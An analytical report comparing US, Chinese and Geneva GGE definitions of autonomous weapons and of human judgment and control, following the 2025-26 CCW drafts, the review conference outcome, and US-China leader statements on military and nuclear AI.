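Just Security gives a good test case in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a drone swarm at it 20 minutes later. The directive lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous at first. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

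After two minutes of driving across country at 30 kilometers per hour, a tank could be anywhere within one kilometer of its starting point, an area of about 3 square kilometers. After 20 minutes, the radius is 10 kilometers and the area is about 314 square kilometers, which may contain tanks from other units, including friendly ones. Unless something has tracked the original tanks continuously, a drone can't distinguish them from the others. It can only look for objects that resemble a tank, so it is searching for a type of target rather than a specific target group.

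The best reading is that the swarm remains semi-autonomous while it follows the tanks the operator selected, and becomes autonomous when it starts a new search. The directive supports this reading because it bars combatant commanders from using autonomous weapons outside the exemptions without specific approval, and its limits on time and area weigh against an open-ended search. But a commander could reply that the intention was always to destroy that formation wherever it went, and no text clearly rules this out.

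If the commander's view prevails, the swarm avoids both rounds of senior approval, and officials outside the program lose that chance to ask what else the drones might find in those 314 square kilometers. China's all-five test has a similar weakness. The Chinese developer can avoid it by adding a stop command, just as the American developer can avoid senior approval by describing the targets as a group. In both cases, the weapon may attack exactly as before.

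The Geneva description leaves less room for this. A drone that is out of contact with its operator finds, chooses and attacks a tank without human intervention, and under the December draft it made no difference that a human had defined the target beforehand. The description would probably cover the swarm even if the tanks had stayed together, as long as the drones decided among themselves which tank to hit. The American and Geneva texts differ most on this case.

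Gubrud, who wants a treaty to ban autonomous hunting weapons, saw the problem before the Pentagon defined the term. The Pentagon classed the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous, even though it could search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among several and plan its final approach without contacting anyone. Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, and then list the exceptions states want to keep.

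Scharre and Horowitz objected that a torpedo from the Second World War could already home in on the noise of a ship's propeller, so a definition that broad would make the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Their objection is reasonable for homing itself, but a missile that searches a wide stretch of sea may come across many more unintended targets than a torpedo fired at a nearby ship. The Pentagon could account for this difference by limiting how far and for how long a weapon may search before its operator has to select the target again.

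### Software that proposes targets

A sixth case fits none of these definitions well. A program combines drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images into a ranked list of people or buildings to attack. An officer approves a target from the list, and an ordinary aircraft bombs it. No autonomous weapon is involved, but the program may have more influence on who dies than a Harpy's software has on which radar it hits.

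Sari explains that in military doctrine, target selection is a long process that narrows a large pool of candidates in stages. An autonomous weapon usually performs only the last part, such as matching an object to a profile. A headquarters has far more computing power and data than a drone, and its software can shape the earlier stages. By the time an officer sees a list of targets, the software may have discarded thousands of alternatives.

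The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to the targeting program. China's description requires a lethal payload, so it does not cover the program either. China also argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain", such as in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concern. But it describes that chain as beginning with observation, orientation and decision, which targeting software helps with. By this reasoning, China has grounds to worry about such software even though its description excludes it.

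CSIS proposes extending the American definition to any agent, including software that commands weapons, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that on its own sends drones to attack. It would not cover one that waits for an officer to approve each target, even if the approvals are as hasty as those of Israel's Lavender operators. To address hasty approvals, the Pentagon would need a rule about their quality, such as a minimum amount of evidence the officer must see.

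It has become less certain whether the definition under discussion in Geneva covers software that supports targeting decisions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier rolling text would not cover such software. That draft required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count as part of the system, since the battery can fire without it. The September report requires only that the parts operate together.

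The chair told delegates that the new phrase had the same meaning. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because a network can connect sensors, software and weapons in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Its components might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because they could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review the components' legality as weapons.

Human approval would normally take the program outside the description. But if the approval step is a setting that someone can switch off, the whole network is arguably capable of attacking without approval. Gubrud calls weapons that need only a human "go" nearly autonomous, for much the same reason. To keep such a network outside the rules, a government would have to show that removing the human takes more than changing a setting.

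### The formulas part by part

The definitions determine which weapons are covered, and the formulas on judgment and control set out what people must do with them. The Geneva column below follows the December draft, except that its description of the weapons comes from September. Negotiators changed other passages before September, and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that wording on human control and protection was removed.

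The legal effect of the Geneva text is also limited. France reminded delegates in September that it was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers it a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations.

| Part | US: appropriate levels of human judgment | China: human control and controllability | Meaningful human control, as Roff and Moyes describe it | GGE: context-appropriate human judgement and control |
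|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not | "Relevant" weapons; a ban only for those with all five characteristics | Attacks with autonomous weapons | Weapons and linked technology capable of choosing and attacking targets with loss of life |
| Stage of the weapon's life | Design to use; senior review starts at formal development | Whole life cycle | Design, each attack and accountability afterwards | Whole life cycle |
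| Human act required | Commanders and operators exercise judgment; no approval of each target | People keep control; no particular act named | A tactical commander decides on each attack with current information | A human assesses legal duties; users limit targets, time, area and number of engagements |
| Power to stop | Part of the definition only for supervised weapons; all need procedures to deactivate functions | Suspension at any time for acceptable weapons; only "efforts" in the 2021 paper | Some potential for timely intervention, possibly by another system | Timely deactivation by people, or a self-deactivation or self-destruct mechanism |
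| Limits on learning | No specific ban; testing, and new review if algorithms change substantially | Learning beyond human expectations is one of the five characteristics | The technology must be predictable | No significant change to mission parameters without a human |
| Legal effect | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | Diplomatic position; binds nobody | Proposal; binds nobody | Adopted by consensus in revised form; not a treaty |

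## How states in Geneva combined judgment and control in one text

In 2019 the CCW states endorsed eleven Guiding Principles on autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The principles contain neither "human judgment" nor "meaningful human control". Under one principle, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under another, human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. How much interaction is needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

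Both governments could accept this text without changing their positions. It matched the American view that the right amount of human involvement varies with the setting. China's 2021 position paper follows the text closely in its clause on interaction.

The dispute over judgment and control returned when states wanted something closer to rules. In 2023 they told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature" and to report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In 2024 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began circulating a draft called the rolling text, which soon included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates were still debating what this phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

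### What each part of the phrase concedes

"Context-appropriate" is a concession to the United States and other governments that reject a fixed minimum of human involvement. It serves the same purpose as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive. "Human judgement" is also the American term, which China had called vague in 2016.

"Control" is a concession to the many states that had asked for human control since the talks began, and it suits China too. The text joins "judgment" and "control" with "and", so on its face it requires both. This matters because a commander can exercise judgment at launch and have no control afterwards.

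Campaigners gave up the word "meaningful". UNODA listed a side event at the GGE's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Some campaigners were willing to do without the word. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) told the chair that it would accept either phrase, as long as states banned weapons that inherently lacked such control.

The sentence containing the phrase is also a compromise. In the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. This purpose fits the American argument that human control is useful as a means of fighting lawfully. But "is needed" is hard to reconcile with the American argument that less human involvement sometimes produces more lawful attacks.

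### The December 2025 draft

In December the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the section on rules specific to LAWS. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair said the first section should contain only existing obligations. If the phrase had stayed there, states would have been affirming that the law of war already requires human control, which several of them deny. In the new section, it could be a new requirement or merely good practice.

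The November 2024 draft had prohibited LAWS that lacked context-appropriate judgement and control. The December draft dropped that prohibition. It based its bans on existing law and addressed judgement and control through measures that states "should" take. A government that fielded a weapon without human control would therefore only be going against a recommendation, unless one of the bans also covered the weapon.

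The measures were still fairly specific. They included limits on the scale of an operation, a means of deactivation, a responsible chain of command, a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects. A human should assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, with due regard for ethics.

The draft had no rule on when this assessment should happen. In the example of the drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers, one commander might make the assessment only before launching the drone. Another might also watch the valley by video and reassess when a launcher parked beside the school. Both could say they had followed the text, although only the second would have considered the school.

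### From the June text to the September report

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair circulated a revised rolling text on 5 June 2026 and included it in the draft final report of 7 July. The two documents therefore had the same substance, and the red lines that governments and observers set for the July draft also apply to the June text.

This version was stronger than December's in one respect. In January, observers had complained that earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that these requirements were back by July, along with explainability. The ICRC considered the life-cycle requirements, including testing, "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". They would have partly made up for the adjective dropped from the phrase. A predictability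 requirement, for example, would have given testers a reason to reject a drone that fires at camouflage nets.

The text was weaker in another respect, because it no longer included the limit to military objects. The ICRC wanted states to restrict LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can also be a lawful target because of its current use, but the soldiers may get off before the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in those few minutes.

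On 3 September, the second-to-last day, the chair issued another draft and explained the changes, according to the United Nations transcript. He had deleted the paragraph on making and stockpiling unlawful LAWS because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" would water down duties that states already have. He had also softened a requirement about understanding. In December, states had to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but now they had to ensure only that people could understand them. The change is significant because a state could meet the new requirement even if a commander had never learned about the camouflage nets, as long as he could have learned about them from the manual.

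Most of the 15 delegations that responded to the draft before lunch thought it could be the basis for consensus. South Korea said the group had already reached its goal, and Switzerland and Brazil warned against weakening the text further. But the chair sent the paragraphs on human judgement and control, and the adjacent paragraphs, to an informal meeting that evening.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from a Washington Post investigation based on three informed people and documents the newspaper had seen. According to Xinhua's summary, American and Russian diplomats heavily rewrote the text on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026)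 places the main changes in the final 15 hours. The account is credible because diplomats had named the same two countries that same day, when Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that their opposition put agreement in doubt.

| Wording | Where it stood | What happened | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
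| Ban on LAWS without context-appropriate judgement and control | November 2024 draft | Gone by December 2025 | Unclear |
| Use only against military objects | December 2025 draft | Gone by July 2026 | Unclear |
| No making or stockpiling of LAWS that cannot comply with the law | July 2026 draft | Chair deleted it on 3 September | Delegations that rejected "shall" |
| People understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | December 2025 draft | Softened on 3 September to "can be understood" | The chair, who thought understanding hard to ensure |
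| Predictable and reliable operation | July 2026 draft | Deleted on the last day | United States and Russia |
| Regard for ethical considerations | December 2025 draft | Deleted on the last day | United States and Russia |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified, before a strike | Text before the last day | Deleted on the last day | United States and Russia |

The last row matters most to the meaning of the phrase. If a human reviews each target before a strike, that person exercises judgment about that target. Without the review, "human judgement" can mean a decision about the whole mission, as the United States has long used the term.

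The text still referred to both judgment and control on the last afternoon, when Türkiye made a statement about those references. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that they "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law. It also did not accept that they require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye was willing to join the consensus on the basis of that understanding. The group finalized and adopted the report later that evening.

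The chair also explained the new description of LAWS that afternoon. It still covers a weapon for which people have chosen only a category of targets. But the chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that the attack's planners have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. This wording is very close to the American directive's "specific target group". A drone swarm sent at one formation of tanks may therefore fall outside the Geneva description, at least until the tanks scatter. The December draft would probably have covered such a swarm.

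### What the United States said

During the March session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control". Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this wording would not protect civilians or uphold the law.

The American phrase would have changed the standard a great deal. Good faith concerns whether a commander honestly tried to do the right thing, and care concerns how thorough the commander was. The commander who launched the drone into an apparently empty valley could fully meet this standard, whatever the drone did when the families arrived.

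Other delegations objected to "control" because it isn't a term in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether the safeguards can deal with present-day problems, not whether the words are old. The ICRC likewise wanted the text to restate the law and also add specific measures for autonomous weapons.

In September the American delegation was more accommodating in public. On 3 September it said that the draft had the right structure and was a robust enough basis for further work. Its remaining concern was that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly label anything that was not one. It called this a technical exercise and noted that the states represented are parties to different treaties.

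This is a reasonable concern for a country that has not ratified the First Additional Protocol. It also helps explain why the United States would oppose provisions that resemble its own policy. According to Xinhua's summary of the Post investigation, the Pentagon's directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. An American lawyer might be happy for the Pentagon to require reliable weapons but unwilling to let other governments treat reliability as a legal duty.

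But that argument supports labeling the provisions as good practice, not deleting them, and the December draft had already introduced its measures with "should". The Pentagon is also rewriting its directive, so American officials may not have wanted to endorse abroad what they might soon drop at home, though no public evidence shows this was their motive.

### What China said

China said much less. In a speech in October 2024, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that weapon systems should remain under human control and welcomed the GGE's positive progress. A year later the ministry again welcomed the progress and called the CCW the most appropriate forum. The ministry took no position on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in either passage on LAWS. China was not among the 15 delegations that gave first reactions on 3 September, though it helped pay for delegates from other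 countries to attend the session.

China let the report pass by consensus, so it could tolerate a text that still combined judgment with control at that stage. It is harder to tell whether China liked the combination. The plain word "control" matches Chinese policy, and "context-appropriate" leaves each government the discretion China wants in regulating acceptable weapons. But China's demand for suspension at any time is stricter than the December draft.

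The American deletions also gave Beijing something to publicize. The state news agency Xinhua relayed the Post's account to Chinese readers the day after it appeared. China could present itself as the more responsible power on human control without defending a detailed position of its own in the negotiations.

### The fight over "negotiate"

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that a year earlier, 156 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". But the General Assembly decides by majority, and its votes cannot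 override the CCW's consensus rule.

Russia held up the first day of the talks with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Later in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year.

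Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposal as it shrank:

- **Thursday evening.** Every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon.** The proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
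- **Friday night.** This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The text no longer settled whether the instrument would bind anyone.
- **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

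The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold, who plainly favors a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from both countries. The Guardian's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), focuses on the Russian objections. On these accounts, Russia was the main obstacle on the last night, and the United States was content to see the text weakened.

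The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The conference left the experts to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The United States, China and Russia can each block that recommendation.

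"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" because diplomats can elaborate a declaration or a code of conduct as well as a treaty. The new mandate still goes slightly further than the old one, because it requires the experts to produce the instrument itself rather than elements of one.

China entered the talks supporting a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Løvold does not attribute any of the last-night deletions to China. Because Russia refused first, China never had to decide whether to allow a negotiating mandate, and so never had to say whether conditions were ripe. The Chinese and American presidents were making their own statements on human control that same week.

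### Agreement or postponement

Supporters of the phrase can argue that diplomats often agree on general wording first and give it content later. They can also point to what governments accepted along with the phrase. The December measures on limiting targets, time and area resemble the American directive, and the chain of command matters to both the US and Chinese militaries. After more than a decade of talks, a group of 128 states, including Russia, the United States and China, adopted a common description of LAWS. Even Human Rights Watch was ready to build on the September report, though it regretted that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress.

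The other view is that the phrase let governments stop arguing without settling their disagreement, and that a government can now endorse judgement and control while fielding the same weapons as before. Six months before the report, the United States had rejected the word "control" outright. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that it added nothing to the law. The deletions then removed some of the provisions, including human review of targets, that would have made it harder to interpret the phrase as requiring nothing new.

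The second view is more convincing about control. States have agreed, at least provisionally, on several practical measures that the experts can build on. But they have not agreed on whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after launch, the point on which the American and Chinese formulas differ most clearly.

The negotiators got around this in the December draft, which says states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. If the new instrument says "and", the Pentagon would have to give up missiles that nobody can recall, or refuse to sign. If it says "or", a weapon could comply even though no human can suspend it, so China would have to accept less than its own definition of an acceptable weapon requires.

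## What the two presidents agreed on nuclear and military AI

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two years before the Geneva conference. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made such a statement before, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

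Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the presidents had not reached this agreement when they met in Woodside, California, a year earlier. A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a summit in Seoul that dealt with AI and nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to explain what had changed Beijing's mind.

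### Why the nuclear sentence was easier

Neither government had to give anything up. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use. Sullivan told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI.

Using nuclear weapons is also a single, rare decision reserved for a country's top leaders, who usually have some time to make it. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, whereas a warship's crew may have 90 seconds to stop an anti-ship missile. Requiring a person to make the nuclear decision therefore adds very little delay, but the same requirement for every target in a drone war might apply thousands of times a day.

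The wording helped too, because it requires control over a decision rather than a weapon. A government that launches a ballistic missile on its leader's order has kept the Lima promise, even though nobody can call the missile back. "Control" here therefore means roughly what American officials usually call judgment. The United States could accept "human control" in Lima and reject it in Geneva 16 months later without contradicting itself, although a change of president may explain the difference just as well.

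The two leaders agreed on much less for other weapons. According to the next sentence of the American readout, they stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That sentence doesn't mention control or any decision that a person has to make.

### Warning, targeting and advice

Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) summarized the agreement as a choice between people and AI. The agreed sentence comes from a paragraph about AI but doesn't mention it, so it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger that launched missiles whenever sensors detected nuclear explosions. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and software can shape that decision long before a leader makes it.

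In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. It had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. If the computer had shown 200, he would have lost one of his best reasons for doubt. A modern system that used AI to combine satellite and radar data might be wrong less often, but its errors could look more convincing. A leader who acted on such an error would still control the decision, just as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made its own decision to fire.

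The Lima sentence also doesn't cover software that chooses which sites to strike or ranks options for a leader with a few minutes to decide. The United States had already made a broader promise in its 2022 review, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. "Informing" should include at least some warning and advice.

The Lima promise also doesn't cover conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. Suppose an autonomous drone with a conventional warhead, searching for truck-mounted missile launchers, destroys one that carries a nuclear missile. The country that owned the launcher might believe that an attack on its whole nuclear force had begun. Nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, so using the drone wouldn't breach the promise, however much it raised the risk of nuclear war.

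### The dialogue and the incident channel

Sullivan told a reporter he had no assurances that Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, would carry out the Lima agreement. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Before their next summit, in Washington that September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

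Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. It can only have been the first under Trump, because the Lima readout mentions an earlier one. After the summit, the White House announced two arrangements in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. The two countries "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November. They also "agreed to establish" a channel for "SI incidents", which suggests that the channel did not exist yet.

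Neither line mentions weapons or armed forces. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese coast guard ship because its software had misidentified the ship, the channel would be very useful. But the Pentagon might treat the shooting as a naval incident and use military channels, or be unwilling to admit that software had caused it.

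Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But China published its own account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'*.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and three accounts of what they agreed on AI have come out.

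The most specific account is from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was interviewed on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said the presidents agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

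Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned on the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

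In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The remark is about AI in general, and the article contains nothing specific about the military. Xinhua presents it as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two leaders. The only agreement the article attributes to both sides is to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

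| Source of the commitment | Form | What it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | White House readout, attributed to both leaders | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Risks and benefits of SI; SI incidents | Nothing about human control |
| Bessent on Shenzhen | Television interview | Military decisions that SI makes; "major" actions and operations | Be involved |
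| Trump on Shenzhen | Spoken remarks | AI | Nothing specific |
| Xi in Shenzhen | Chinese news agency's account, attributed to Xi | AI in general | Keep control "always" |

That day the presidents put their names to a written declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) goes through it line by line, and none of the lines quoted concerns AI. The declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It could easily have included the Lima sentence, which Russia would then have endorsed too.

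Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described. His phrase "when it says that both sides agree" could mean that a text exists, but neither government appears to have published one. Bessent is a well-placed witness because he had helped prepare the September channel, but he runs the Treasury and has no authority over the Pentagon's weapons.

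### What "involved" requires

In Bessent's first sentence, SI makes the military decisions and humans are involved in them. This is nearly the reverse of the Lima sentence, in which people control the decision. A person involved in a decision might make it, veto it, watch a screen or supply information, whereas a person who controls it determines what happens.

The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status in 2003 was certainly involved in the launch that followed, but had not decided to fire. The Lavender operators were also involved in the strikes they hurriedly approved. If writing the software or switching on the weapon also counts as involvement, then every weapon has human involvement.

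News outlets quickly made the promise sound stronger. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) uses "in charge" in its headline and "in the loop" in its summary, and the Voice of America headline uses "human control". Bessent used none of these phrases in the remarks that Reuters quoted. Udinmwen also writes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

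The White House uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean all AI, but a Chinese official could reasonably take it to mean only systems that far surpass people. Even if the term covers all AI, a promise about AI might not cover simple autonomous weapons such as the Harpy.

### What "major" leaves out

Bessent gave the threshold in two forms, "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation". American military doctrine uses "major operation" for a series of battles, engagements and strikes that commanders coordinate to achieve a strategic or operational objective. Bessent probably didn't have this technical definition in mind, but even in ordinary usage a single shot from one weapon isn't a major operation.

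If an admiral orders a three-day campaign against an enemy fleet and releases 300 autonomous drones, the admiral has met Bessent's condition before the first drone finds a target, because a human launched the operation. Each drone may then choose what to attack without anyone's approval. The promise would restrict software that starts a campaign by itself, which neither government is known to want.

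The threshold depends on the scale of an action, not its consequences, so it may leave out small but dangerous accidents. If an uncrewed patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait sank a Chinese coast guard vessel on its own, that would hardly be a major operation, but it could start a war that neither president had chosen.

Each government would also decide for itself which actions are major. A commander could divide a large offensive into many small actions and describe none of them as major.

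The broader phrase, "any military decisions that SI makes", has no such threshold. But it can't mean that a person must approve each decision, because that would forbid a ship's defensive gun from firing in automatic mode and require approval whenever software reroutes supply trucks. The phrase can cover every decision only if very light human involvement is enough. Bessent limited his firmer requirement, that SI must not be autonomous, to major actions.

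### Whether either government would have to change its policy

The United States almost certainly wouldn't have to change its policy to satisfy Bessent's wording, because the Pentagon directive's standard of appropriate human judgment is already more demanding than involvement. The Pentagon could even delete the directive's core sentence in the update that Trump ordered and still satisfy that wording, as long as people launched its operations.

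China wouldn't have to change its published policy either. Its 2022 working paper requires that people be able to suspend the autonomous weapons it classes as acceptable at any time, which is much stricter than anything Bessent described. The PLA's internal rules are mostly secret, so a Chinese program might have to change. But the PLA strongly prefers centralized command, so it is unlikely to let software start an offensive.

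Xi's sentence would be harder to satisfy if both governments adopted it and applied it to weapons. If weapons always had to be under "human control", as China's 2022 paper uses the term, missiles that nobody can stop after launch would be excluded. The United States has such missiles, and the PLA presumably does too. That may be why the sentence has stayed general.

Using nuclear weapons would surely be a major military action, so Bessent's formula covers it too, but the formula requires only that a human be involved. If officials came to treat Shenzhen as the current agreement and forgot Lima, the promise about nuclear weapons would be weaker.

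### A foundation, or words that cost nothing

Sullivan defended the Lima sentence as a beginning: "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He thought it dangerous in the long term for two nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas. Officials on both sides can cite an agreed principle when they propose a more detailed rule, without arguing again about whether a rule is needed. Positions have also changed. China accepted in Lima what it had not accepted at Woodside, and Trump went from wanting no guardrails to wanting some in eight weeks. The two sides reached the Shenzhen understanding three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China, so their rivalry doesn't prevent them from talking.

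Skeptics can answer that promises are easy to make when they require no one to change anything. The two governments did little to build on the Lima statement. They last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, a year before that statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Officials have met quietly this year, but about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, Reuters, 2026) reports that Putin said the three-power declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. In the same article, Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the declaration's sentence on nuclear war but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

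American conduct in Geneva also supports the skeptics. About eleven weeks before Bessent's interview, American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed the requirement that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike. If the US government wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions, it could have kept that requirement or at least proposed a milder one.

The history of the sentence about nuclear war supports both views. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles and welcomed an agreement to set up risk reduction centers in both capitals. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. The difference in the 1980s was that the two governments were also negotiating seriously about weapons.

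By that standard, the Lima meeting is worth more than the Shenzhen one. The White House published a sentence from it in both leaders' names, about a decision that everyone can identify. Bessent's account is so far one official's description of a conversation, and Chinese diplomats could deny it without contradicting anything their government has published. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments published the same sentence about military AI there, even one as weak as Bessent's, their officials would at least have a common text to make more precise.

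## Reliability and testing as a shared military interest

Both armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that do what their commanders expect, whatever the two presidents publish. A drone that attacks the wrong ship wastes its warhead, may kill friendly sailors and could start a fight that nobody ordered. The US Department of Defense has set out this part of human control in detail. In its directive, the testing rules come straight after the core sentence on human judgment, and they apply even when a weapon is exempt from senior review or has a waiver for urgent military need.

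### How the Pentagon must test these weapons

Suppose the Navy wants a drone that searches for enemy warships at sea and attacks the ones it recognizes. Engineers first have to verify that the drone meets its specification and validate that it does the job its users need. The drone might pass verification by recognizing every ship in the specified set of images, but fail validation because real crews hang netting over their decks and the drone doesn't recognize the covered ships.

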